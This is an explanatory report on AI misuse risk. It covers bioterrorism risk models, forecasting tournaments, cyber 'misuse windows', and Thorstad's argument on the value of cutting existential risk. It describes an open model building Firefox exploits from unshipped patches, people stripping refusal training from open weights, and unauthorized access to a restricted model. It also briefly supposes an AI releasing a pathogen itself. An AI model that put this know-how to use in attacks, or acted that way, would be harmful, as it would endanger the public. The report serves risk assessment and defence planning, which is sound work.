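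The yearly risk depends on how long would-be attackers keep trying. Righetti looked at old bomb plots and attempts to get biological weapons and, as a rough check, at how quickly people abandon diets and gym memberships. He concluded that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort required doubles, so only about 8% of those who put in a month would still be trying after a year. At present, nearly all the novices who would succeed are among the most persistent. To raise the risk much, AI would have to help people succeed within three to six months, before most of them give up.

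The third factor is the share who could also deal with the practical obstacles, such as getting materials, staying undetected and releasing the virus. Righetti applies this only to people who have already managed the laboratory work, who are probably more competent than most. (One of his tables labels this factor as the share who would be caught, but his text and his totals treat it as the share who succeed.)

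The fourth is how many of the people who could do all this would try in a given year, and it has the least evidence. Righetti reviewed past cases and found about two in thirty years in which someone with a science degree might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. He also compared the rate with publicly known plots to assassinate American presidents, which come to about 0.08 per million Americans a year. Public records may miss many cases. They show about one incident involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

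The table gives the current values of these four factors and the values Righetti assumes if AI becomes a good coach for both the laboratory work and the planning. The last row gives their product.

| | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.05%, then 1% |
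| Of those, could manage the rest | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts a year per million who could | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Chance of an attack in a year | 0.59%, then 1.2% | 0.16%, then 3.4% | 0.03%, then 1.0% |

The last row adds up to a 0.77% chance of an attack each year now, and 5.6% with the AI coach. Righetti's fifth factor is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, which he puts at about 20%. He gets this from a 40% chance that any known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks the right one and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The yearly risk of an epidemic is therefore 0.15% now and 1.1% with the coach. Righetti's own figures, calculated by drawing each factor at random from its range many thousands of times, are 0.15% and 1.05%, which would add up to 1.5% and 10% over ten years.

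The AI coach also changes who carries out most of the attacks in the model. At present, biologists with PhDs account for about three quarters of them, although they are less than 0.1% of the people in the model. With the coach, they account for about a fifth, and science graduates for about three fifths.

This helps explain why Parry and colleagues' forecasters were so little swayed by results about novices. They thought a fivefold improvement in novices' success would only about double the risk. Multiplying the success of the two less expert groups in Righetti's table by five, with nothing else changed, also roughly doubles the risk, because so much of it comes from people who are already experts.

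His own estimate of the increase is sevenfold because he changes several assumptions at once. He assumes that an AI able to coach graduates would also double the success rate of people with PhDs, and that more people would try if they knew AI had improved their chances. Without the second assumption, the yearly risk with the AI coach would be about 0.7% rather than 1.1%. There is no data on whether would-be terrorists respond to their odds in this way, although it seems plausible that at least some do.

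The sixth factor is the number of deaths if the epidemic takes off, which Righetti puts at 2.5 million based on natural pandemics. He gives the expected toll as 2,000 deaths a year now and 14,000 with the coach. These are roughly the medians of his random draws. Multiplying the central estimates gives about 3,750 and 26,000. The average is higher than the median because a few of the draws produce enormous epidemics, and a government comparing this danger with others would want the average.

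Righetti thinks that if AI or some other technology also helped attackers find new viruses, the chance of an epidemic would rise to 1.3% a year and the toll to about 52,000.

He is very unsure of these estimates. His 90% range for the yearly risk with the AI coach runs from 0.15% to 12.75%. Over ten years that would be 1.5% to 74%, so the model alone cannot settle whether a misuse window would be a modest danger or a probable disaster. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and entered their own numbers, which gave a median yearly risk of 0.1% now and 0.6% with the coach.

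GovAI's online abstract, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives 0.1% and 0.6% as Righetti's own conclusion. This section uses the figures from the full report, which seems to be the later version.

Righetti's 1.05% and the 2025 survey's 1.5% do not independently confirm each other, because Righetti helped to run the survey and used its answers in choosing several of his factors. The two figures also cover different events. Righetti counts smaller epidemics, with 10,000 deaths rather than the survey's 100,000, but only those that lone attackers cause.

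The model shows where people disagree better than the survey does. Trials like Active Site's can narrow the range of estimates for laboratory success, but not for the number of people who want to start an epidemic. Police and intelligence agencies may have better information about that number than any academic.

### Much larger catastrophes

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far smaller than one that threatens civilisation. For the larger events, the main source is still the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people made forecasts and debated them between June and October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The questions covered engineered pathogens in general, with or without AI, whether released deliberately or accidentally.

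Clancy's yearly rates for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, come from this tournament. The biosecurity experts' rate peaked between 2030 and 2050, while the superforecasters' hardly changed. The decades after 2050 therefore make up a much larger share of the superforecasters' cumulative forecast. The superforecasters' forecast rises by 1.25 percentage points from 2030 to 2050 and by 2.5 points after 2050. The experts' forecast rises by 6.8 points from 2030 to 2050 and by 2.25 points after 2050.

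It is unclear how much of the rise and fall in the experts' estimates is specific to engineered pandemics. They also expected the yearly chance of a natural pandemic of the same size to rise, from 0.14% before 2030 to 0.21% afterwards, and then fall to 0.07%. This rise was proportionally smaller than the one for engineered pandemics, but it suggests that something more general, or noise, explains part of the pattern.

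The experts' highest rate for engineered pathogens is close to the historical rate for all diseases. Most teams in the tournament estimated that events in which pathogens killed 1% of humanity within five years had happened at a rate of about 0.3% to 0.35% a year, though they disagreed about which centuries to count.

There are reasons to be wary of the experts' numbers. Only 14 experts took part, the forecasts are old, and the organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. The organisers say their biosecurity experts were probably more worried than the profession as a whole.

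The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. The median expert expected no attack with a biological weapon, by a state or anyone else, to kill 100,000 people by 2050, but the median forecast for an engineered pathogen killing some 80 million by then was 8%. Accidents could explain part of the difference. Williams also suggests that the experts may have been thinking of routes the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself, or may not have considered how their answers related to each other.

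The superforecasters were more consistent. They expected 0.038 100,000-death attacks by 2050 from terrorists and other non-state actors, and 0.15 from states. Over the 28 years from the tournament to 2050, that is about 0.14% a year for non-state actors and about 0.5% a year for states. The non-state figure is close to Righetti's 0.15% for lone attackers without better AI, though his estimate is for an event ten times smaller. If the state figure is roughly right, most of the danger from biological weapons comes from governments, which Righetti's model excludes.

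Several forecasters expected few attacks because they could not see why a state would choose a weapon it could not aim when it had bombs and bullets. Others replied that such weapons might appeal to a country without nuclear arms, or to someone who wanted to kill everyone. Most teams thought technology would increase the number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen, and several thought making one would be easier than defending against it.

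Before and after the tournament, the organisers also asked about two worse outcomes from engineered pathogens. One was a catastrophe in which at least 10% of humanity died within five years. The other was extinction, which they defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

| Engineered pathogen, by 2100 | Biosecurity experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of humanity | 10.25% | 4% |
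| Kills at least 10% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Extinction | 1% | 0.01% |

The groups disagree much more about the largest losses than about smaller ones. If a pathogen killed a tenth of humanity, the experts' figures imply about a one in three chance that the species would die out, compared with about one in eighty for the superforecasters. Only seven experts answered the last two questions in the final survey, so a few different respondents could easily have changed the experts' medians. Clancy calculated that the experts' estimate of yearly extinction risk was 140 times the superforecasters', and leans towards the superforecasters' estimate.

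This disagreement matters much more for arguments about the far future than for deciding how many vaccines to store. The tournament's figures show the chance falling steeply as the death toll rises, but they start at 80 million deaths. Nobody seems to have made a good estimate of how much the chance falls between 100,000 and 80 million. The 2022 experts put the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 80 million before 2030 at 0.18%, and the 2025 experts put the yearly chance of one that kills 100,000 at 0.3%. If both were right, more than half of the epidemics that killed 100,000 would go on to kill 80 million, which is very hard to believe. More likely, the earlier group was more pessimistic.

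### Cyberattacks

There appears to be no published figure for cyberattacks comparable to these. Researchers have estimated how much damage AI might add to ordinary crime, but that differs from the yearly chance that an attack will, say, cut off a country's electricity for weeks.

One model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The researchers asked human experts, and LLMs playing the part of experts, to estimate the risk at three levels of AI ability, the highest of which no existing model had reached. As the assumed ability rose, the humans' estimates spread further towards extreme outcomes, because the experts had less experience to draw on. The LLMs' estimates stayed bunched around the middle, so using them in place of human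 experts would probably understate the chance of the worst losses.

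## What opens a misuse window, and what would close it?

These yearly figures don't measure how long the danger would last. In the simplest view, a misuse window opens on the day a dangerous capability comes within reach of many people and closes on the day defences are in place where people need them. If the defences came first, there would be no window. If a model that could guide novices through making a virus became freely available in 2028, and the world had good defences against such viruses by 2033, the window would last five years.

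An earlier date matters too, namely the day the first model with the capability exists, usually inside one company. The time from then until many people have the capability is the *diffusion lag*. The time from then until the defences are in place can be called the *defence time*. If defenders start work on the first day, then:

length of window = defence time − diffusion lag

With a lag of five months, a defence time of 18 months leaves a window of 13 months, while a defence time of three months leaves none. Each month defenders delay starting adds a month to the window. In practice the window has no sharp start or end, because a capability spreads gradually and defences reach some places long before others.

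### The opening date

Developers can delay the opening of a misuse window by staged release, giving a new model to a few vetted users before everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company warned that people could misuse the model to find unknown flaws and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. It therefore gave access only to selected technology, cybersecurity and financial organisations, through Project Glasswing. Bloomberg reported that a handful of people from a private online forum gained access to the model anyway on the day of the announcement.

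One company's staged release works only until another company publishes a model as good. The makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, matter most here. To measure how far these models trail the best closed ones, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short security tasks and a set of simulated networks to attack, and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

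AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. It puts less weight on the simulated attacks because there were few of them and the networks had no active defenders. It also says the result does not predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

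Other measurements give similar lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. Its *Open-weight models* page records an October estimate of six to seven months on cyber tests alone.

If a lag of four to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, open models would reach its level between August and November 2026. The publisher of an open model can add a little time by delaying its release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while security partners tested it. Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw the model or monitor its use, and users can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests.

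Staged release therefore gives defenders extra time only until a rival publishes an equivalent model. If a rival will do so in six months, keeping a model private for two years gives defenders about six months, unless the rival also waits.

### Using the time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". *Helen Toner*, the Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview, defines it as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner says she thinks it is more realistic, and less authoritarian, to accept that dangerous capabilities will spread and to make good use of the time before they do. She opposes the argument that governments must stop the spread because advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier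 and enough people would carry them out.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling the spread gets harder as more developers can build advanced systems, and that such control also blocks useful applications. Their framework includes measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For an engineered pandemic, these could include refusing suspicious DNA orders, wearing masks and treating patients in hospital.

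The two proposals are compatible, but they fail in different ways. A buffer is useless if nobody uses it to prepare. Adaptation can continue after the buffer runs out, but by then attackers have the capability too. A remedy may not make attacks rarer, and it shortens the window only if it keeps an attack from becoming a catastrophe.

### Closing the gap in a web browser

Cybersecurity is the easiest place to see how long defence takes, because software companies record when they find and fix flaws. The browser Firefox is unusually well documented, and its maker, Mozilla, has used several generations of AI models to search it for flaws.

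Finding flaws has become fast. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 discovered 22 in Firefox in two weeks, of which Mozilla rated 14 as high-severity. Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 flaws in a single release, as it described in *The zero-days are numbered*. ("Zero-days" are flaws that the software's makers do not know about.)

Mozilla, at least, has kept up with fixing security bugs. Buntz (2026), in *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity*, reports that it fixed 31 in Firefox in April 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Few organisations have a team that could check and ship that many fixes in a month.

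Installing the fixes is much slower. The median time companies took to patch critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). IT teams often have to test a patch in case it crashes something, and many patches mean switching a system off for a while, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Even for its browser, Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

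Slow patching matters more because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take specialists a long time. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 patched flaws in the core of Windows, the model produced its first demonstration exploit in 31 minutes and eight distinct exploits in all, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. The Decoder quotes the researchers as concluding that one person could now work through a month's patches "in a single afternoon".

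Each flaw also has a second, smaller window, between the release of a fix and its installation. The months of lag protect people from flaws that only the best models can find, but once a fix is public, an attacker with a much weaker model may be able to use it to attack unpatched systems. One security firm told Axios that it had seen an attacker build an exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public and aim it at government customers. A company that patched at the median speed would have stayed exposed for about 42 more days.

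Epoch AI showed in October 2026 that open models can already do this. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3 details of a Firefox version and access to the code changes that Mozilla had made public but not yet shipped. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, the model built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours for each. If a user visited a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 and relied on an unpublished flaw to escape the sandbox meant to contain a hostile page. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. The same approach cost about $100,000 against Google's Chrome and failed.

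Old systems are the last to be secured. Hospitals, factories and power companies run equipment that the manufacturer may no longer support, or that was never designed to go online. In ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, Sam Thornton of the security firm Bridewell says that older operational systems may be difficult to patch or unable to support modern security controls. If no patch exists, there is no median patching time to measure. The defence time is then however long it takes to replace or disconnect the machine, which may be decades.

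So the window might last weeks for Firefox itself, several months for an ordinary company, and as long as the system stays in service for an old control system. A cyberattack that killed very many people would probably go through something like an old control system.

### Closing the gap in a pandemic

For biology, even the window's opening date is uncertain. Models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the 2025 trial with novices suggests such knowledge may not be enough to open the window.

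The defences come in sequence, and only the first, screening orders for synthetic DNA, works before an attack. Sellers can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious customers. An industry group has done this voluntarily since 2009, but mandatory screening was still hypothetical in the 2025 survey of experts. Enough countries need screening laws that a customer refused in one can't order from another, and passing those laws takes much longer than the technical work.

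If an attacker gets through, somebody has to notice the outbreak. Doctors in Wuhan spotted the first cluster of COVID-19 in late December 2019, probably a month or more after the first infections. Protective equipment can then slow the spread if it has already been stockpiled, but many countries ran short of masks for months in 2020. Vaccines take longest. Scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine about eleven months later. Two years after that, most people in low-income countries had not had a single dose. In 2021 the G7 governments backed a target of 100 days for developing a vaccine against the next pandemic.

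No single step closes the window. Suppose that doctors detect an outbreak at 100 cases and that cases double every four days. In 100 days they would double 25 times, enough to infect everybody on Earth who could catch the disease, so a vaccine that met a 100-day target would arrive too late. If masks and clean air stretched the doubling time to 16 days, there would be about 7,600 cases by day 100, and the vaccine could stop the epidemic. But if the vaccine took eleven months, as it did for COVID-19, even the slower outbreak would have passed 100 million cases.

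The biological window would therefore close when the whole chain, from detection to vaccination, is faster than the pathogen. Most of that chain has to be built before an attack. There is no biological counterpart to Verizon's 43 days, because only a pandemic gives the whole chain a real test.

### What developers and agencies said in 2026

Officials and companies broadly agree that AI may help attackers first and defenders later. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the UK intelligence agency GCHQ, called it an "inconvenient truth" that attacks using AI will grow while automated defence may struggle to keep up. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he argued that the obstacle is mostly organisational. Defenders must show that an automatic change will not stop the business from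 working before they make it, while attackers can run an AI agent on a network without caring what it breaks.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks this understates the risks attackers face. He points out in Global Security Mag that attackers also have to keep their agents from being noticed, since one that scans the wrong target could get them arrested, whereas an engineer whose AI breaks the company network faces at worst discipline or a lawsuit. The risk of arrest matters to criminals, but it matters less to people working for a hostile state and not at all to somebody who expects to die in the attack.

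In April, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that tools like Mythos Preview could be a "net positive" if properly secured, TechRadar reported. By November he was warning of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. The NCSC said then that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. These warnings are compatible with Horne's April statement, because they concern the near term and he was describing how things might eventually turn out. Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, had described both stages a year earlier. He expected a "painful correction" for firms that could not use AI to defend themselves, followed by "a far better situation", The Independent reported.

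Mozilla is the most optimistic. It argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expert effort finding one flaw, while defenders had to find them all. If machines find every flaw with little effort, that advantage shrinks. NCC Group, a security company, adds that defenders can more easily use the best models, and that each flaw they fix leaves fewer for attackers to find.

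These arguments explain why the defender could eventually win, but nobody in this debate has said when. Mozilla also had early access to Mythos Preview, owns the code it was fixing, and can send an update to hundreds of millions of people, none of which is true of a water company.

### When a new model arrives before the last gap has closed

So far the model has assumed a single dangerous capability, but better AI systems keep coming. Each may find flaws that the previous one missed, or help with a step in making a pathogen that the previous one could not. If every generation opens a new window before the last has closed, the windows will merge into one with no obvious end.

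The two-date model shows when this would happen. If a new generation arrives every six months and the diffusion lag is always five months, each generation opens a window five months after it appears, and a new window opens every six months. These figures are illustrative, though the lag is close to the measured ones.

| Defence time | Each generation's window | What happens over time |
|---|---|---|
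| 3 months | None | Defences always arrive first |
| 8 months | 3 months | Three dangerous months, then three safe ones |
| 18 months | 13 months | Two or three windows open at once |
| 5 years | 55 months | Nine or ten windows open at once |

The windows merge if defence takes longer than the lag plus the interval between generations, which here total 11 months. If five generations each brought a new danger and defence took 18 months, the merged window would last 37 months instead of 13. If dangerous new generations never stopped coming, it would never close. The yearly hazard could also be higher in a merged window, since attackers would have several unfixed weaknesses to choose from.

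Firefox provides some evidence for the objection. In April 2026 Bobby Holley, Mozilla's chief technology officer for Firefox, wrote of security flaws that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all." Less than seven months later OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, and said its researchers had used it to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, confirmed in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) that several generations of AI models had already helped harden the code. Mythos Preview therefore missed some flaws, though Holley may still be right about a later model.

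It is much less clear that this opened a window for attackers. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected, approved customers, and Mozilla has already fixed many of the 81 flaws. If a new generation reaches defenders first and they fix what it finds within the lag, no window opens. The model that worked against Firefox was the much weaker GLM-5.3, because it could read fixes that users did not have yet and because the browser's sandbox still had a hole after months of AI testing.

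The objection is therefore stronger the slower the defence is. Organisations that take more than a year to respond, or that run machines nobody can patch, probably face one long window already. The opening date of the next model hardly matters for them, because they still have the weaknesses that earlier models can exploit. In November, Horne similarly blamed the expected rise in attacks on vulnerabilities that people had tolerated for too long.

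Unlike patches, some defences work without knowledge of the particular attack, so a new model does not make them obsolete. Mozilla has rewritten parts of Firefox in Rust, a programming language that rules out some very common kinds of flaw, but says it cannot stop all other work to rewrite decades of older code. If AI greatly reduced the work of rewriting, it could close a whole class of windows at once. In biology, masks and air filters work against a virus nobody has seen before, whereas a list of forbidden DNA sequences has to be updated whenever somebody designs a new dangerous one. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which organisations' AI agents find and patch flaws in the software they run, without waiting for the vendor. That would cut the defence time, though it would be hard to do on equipment too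 old to change.

### How anyone could tell that a window is closing

Since a few quiet years are weak evidence, it would be better to measure the gap directly. For software, the gap is the time between the first working exploit for a flaw and the installation of the fix. It is growing because exploits are arriving sooner and fixes later. Companies took longer to patch in 2025 than in 2024, while Digital Today reports attacks on two flaws within 20 hours and ten hours of disclosure, and others that came before any patch. If the window were closing, the gap would shrink over several generations of models, and it would have to shrink for the slowest tenth of organisations as well as the median one, because attackers can choose their targets.

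Epoch AI's experiment suggests another measure, the price of a successful attack. Researchers could repeat the experiment every six months with the best open model available, against the same browsers, hospital systems and industrial controllers. Defenders would be gaining if the cost of breaking into Firefox rose from $1,000 to $100,000 even as the models improved, and losing if Chrome became as cheap to attack as Firefox was in October 2026. A single failure to break in proves little, because a better model might succeed.

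Measuring biological defences would require deliberate tests. Each year, investigators could order disguised fragments of dangerous viruses from DNA sellers around the world and count how many sellers shipped them. They could release a harmless tracer in a city and time how long the health authorities took to notice. Governments could rehearse the full process of vaccine production against an unfamiliar virus and publish the number of days from genome to first dose.

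## How steep and lasting must the fall in risk be?

Suppose those measurements came out well and the misuse window closed in the 2030s. How much would it have been worth to prevent a catastrophe before then? Anyone alive at the time would have had an obvious reason to prevent it. Many philosophers think the far future gives a vastly greater reason, because an existential catastrophe would also prevent everything that might have come later. Thorstad uses the term *astronomical value thesis* for their claim that the best available ways to reduce existential risk today have astronomical value.

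People who believe that reducing existential risk has astronomical value often also believe that the risk is very high, and they usually think the high risk supports their view. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that it does the reverse. If risk is high and stays high, humanity will probably not last long whatever anybody does now, which leaves less of a future to save. Anyone who holds both beliefs has to expect the risk to fall soon, very far and permanently.

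### If the risk never changes

The argument starts from a simple model. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of the article, credits it to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, so one of the best-known believers in high risk helped to build it. It has five assumptions:

1. What matters is the expected total value of the future, and a life counts the same whenever somebody lives it.
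2. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*.
3. The risk of existential catastrophe is the same, *r*, in every century.
4. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.
5. Action today changes the risk in the present century only.

Thorstad grants the first assumption for the sake of argument. Many people reject it, but he wants a conclusion that his opponents cannot dismiss by pointing to a difference in ethics.

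The present century adds *v* if humanity survives it, which has a chance of 1 − *r*. The next century adds *v* if humanity survives both, and so on for ever. The sum is:

value of the future = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, for example by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. Humanity's chance of surviving the century goes up by *f* × *r*, or two percentage points. In the worlds this saves, people get the present century and everything after it, which together are worth *v*/*r*, or five centuries. Multiplying the two gives:

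value of the cut = f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. If the risk were 2% a century instead of 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would save a tenth as many worlds, but each would have ten times as long a future on average. The cut is worth a tenth of a century in both cases, and removing all of this century's risk would be worth one century.

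Cutting the risk by 1% would do a lot of good by ordinary standards. If ten billion people are alive throughout a century, they live a trillion years between them, so a 1% cut is worth ten billion years of life. Thorstad estimates that the best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100, so the cut would do as much good as $1 trillion spent on those programmes. But an action that removed only a trillionth of the risk would be worth about one year of life, and Thorstad thinks that lifting several people out of poverty may well be better.

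He tries several ways to rescue the astronomical value thesis within this model. One is to measure the cut in risk in percentage points, since going from 20% to 10% may be harder than going from 2% to 1%. This makes things worse for the pessimist, because removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 0.2%.

Another option is to drop the fifth assumption and let today's actions lower the risk in every future century. At a starting risk of 20%, a permanent 10% cut would be worth only 0.56*v*, and a permanent 90% cut would be worth 45*v*. Abolishing all risk for the next ten centuries, before it returned to 20%, would be worth 10*v*. Only abolishing it for all time would have infinite value, and Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do that.

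### If the risk falls

That leaves the third assumption. In the time-of-perils model, the risk is *r* for the first *N* centuries and then drops to a much lower residual risk, *s*, for the rest of time. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* now has two parts:

value of the cut = f v [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f r (1 − r)^(N−1) V_SAFE

The first part is the gain during the perilous period, which is at most *fv*. The second part can be much larger. It is the extra chance of surviving this century, *fr*, times the chance of surviving the remaining perilous centuries, times V_SAFE, the value of the future after those centuries. The simple model with the lower risk gives V_SAFE as v(1 − s)/s, or roughly *v*/*s*.

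These are Thorstad's values for a 10% cut when the risk in the perilous period is 20% a century:

| Residual risk per century | Perilous period of 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 3.0v |

(One sentence in his draft gives 160 centuries for the two-century case with 0.1% residual risk. That is the figure for 0.01%.)

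If risk never fell, the same cut would be worth 0.1*v*. A fall to 0.1% after two centuries would make it worth 160 times as much, but the same fall after twenty centuries only four times as much.

Thorstad uses two cases to explain why the period must be short. In the first, you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and if you survive you will probably have a long and happy life. It makes sense to do a great deal to get through the weekend. In the second, you have the same 20% chance of dying on every day of the coming year. Your chance of surviving the year is about 1 in 10^35. Improving today's odds hardly changes that, so you would do better to make the days you have left as pleasant as possible.

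The risk that remains after the time of perils must also be low, because otherwise surviving that period would not gain much. Someone who would face a 20% chance of dying each month after the weekend would have less reason to give up everything to survive it.

Shortening the perilous period raises the value of the 10% cut only up to a limit. With a residual risk of 0.1%, the cut is worth 16*v* if the period lasts two centuries and 20*v* if it lasts one, and no shorter period in this model could raise it further. Lowering the residual risk has no such limit, since each tenfold reduction makes the safe future about ten times as long.

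The model also assumes that the low risk lasts for ever. To see how much depends on this, suppose that risk fell to 0.1% a century after two perilous centuries but later went back to 20% and stayed there. This table uses Thorstad's model with that one change:

| How long the low risk lasts | Value of a 10% cut today |
|---|---|
| It never arrives | 0.1v |
| 1,000 years | 0.3v |
| 10,000 years | 1.6v |
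| 100,000 years | 10v |
| For ever | 16v |

A thousand safe years would be a great achievement, but they would do almost nothing to support the astronomical value thesis. Ten thousand safe years, about as long as people have farmed, would be worth the same as a permanent fall in risk to 1% per century. So even a very good forecast that risk will decline over the next few centuries covers only the start of the period in which risk must stay low for the thesis to hold.

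### From centuries to a ten-year window

Thorstad's model uses whole centuries, but the same reasoning works in years, which suit a misuse window that might last only ten. If the yearly hazard of extinction is *h* and the window lasts *T* years, cutting the first year's hazard by a fraction *f* raises the chance of getting through the window by f h (1 − h)^(T−1). The last factor is the chance of surviving the other years, and it determines whether the window is short enough for the cut to keep most of its value.

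At a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, the chance of surviving to the last year of a ten-year period is 0.99, and at 1% it is 0.91. Even over a hundred years at 1% a year it is 0.37, compared with a 0.014 chance of reaching the last of Thorstad's twenty centuries at 20% a century. A period counts as short here if its yearly risks add up to well below one. A ten-year period easily meets that condition unless the yearly risk of extinction is near 10%, and the published estimates of misuse risk are far below that, even for attacks that civilisation would survive.

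So the dispute about a misuse window turns on what follows it. Imagine a ten-year window with an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, which adds up to 1%. A programme that ran for the whole window and removed a tenth of the risk would raise humanity's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points. Its value depends on the risk afterwards:

| Risk after the window, per century | Value of the future | Value of the programme |
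|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 0.004v |
| 1% | 99v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 999v | 1v |
| 0.01% | 9,999v | 10v |
| 1 in a million | about 1,000,000v | about 1,000v |

The window itself is the same in every row. Two people could therefore agree on how dangerous the next ten years are, when the defences will arrive and how much the programme would help, and still disagree by a factor of 250,000 about the programme's value.

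The figure in the first column has to include every cause of existential catastrophe, of which misuse is only one.

### If later centuries are worth more

The simple model's second assumption, that every century is worth the same, is probably its least believable, because the future might have far more people living longer and better lives. Thorstad lets the value of a century grow in three ways. The tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one with linear growth, a hundred times as much with quadratic growth, and a thousand times as much with cubic growth. Cubic growth might occur if people settled space in all directions at a constant speed, because the volume they occupied would grow with the cube of time.

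With a constant risk, a cut of a fraction *f* is worth fv/r under linear growth, fv(2 − r)/r² under quadratic growth and fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ under cubic growth. For a 10% cut this gives:

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

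Without growth, a proportional cut in risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Growth makes every cut more valuable, but much more so when the risk is low, because it puts most of the value in late centuries, which a civilisation facing a 20% risk per century will almost certainly not reach. Under cubic growth, the cut is worth over a million times more at a risk of 0.2% than at 20%.

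If value grew exponentially by more than 25% a century (about 0.2% a year), the growth would more than offset a 20% risk per century, and the expected value of the future would be infinite. The thesis would then need no fall in risk. Thorstad replies that nobody expects exponential growth to continue forever. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

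His reply deals with endless growth, but value could also rise quickly to a very high level and stop there. Suppose that risk stays at 20% per century for ever, but that after five centuries each century becomes a million times more valuable than this one because people have spread across many star systems. A 10% cut in this century's risk would then be worth about 33,000*v*, even without a time of perils. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), a pseudonymous blogger's reply, makes the same point. It argues that even a space civilisation doomed to destroy itself within 10,000 years might create enormous value every year, perhaps by running huge numbers of happy digital minds.

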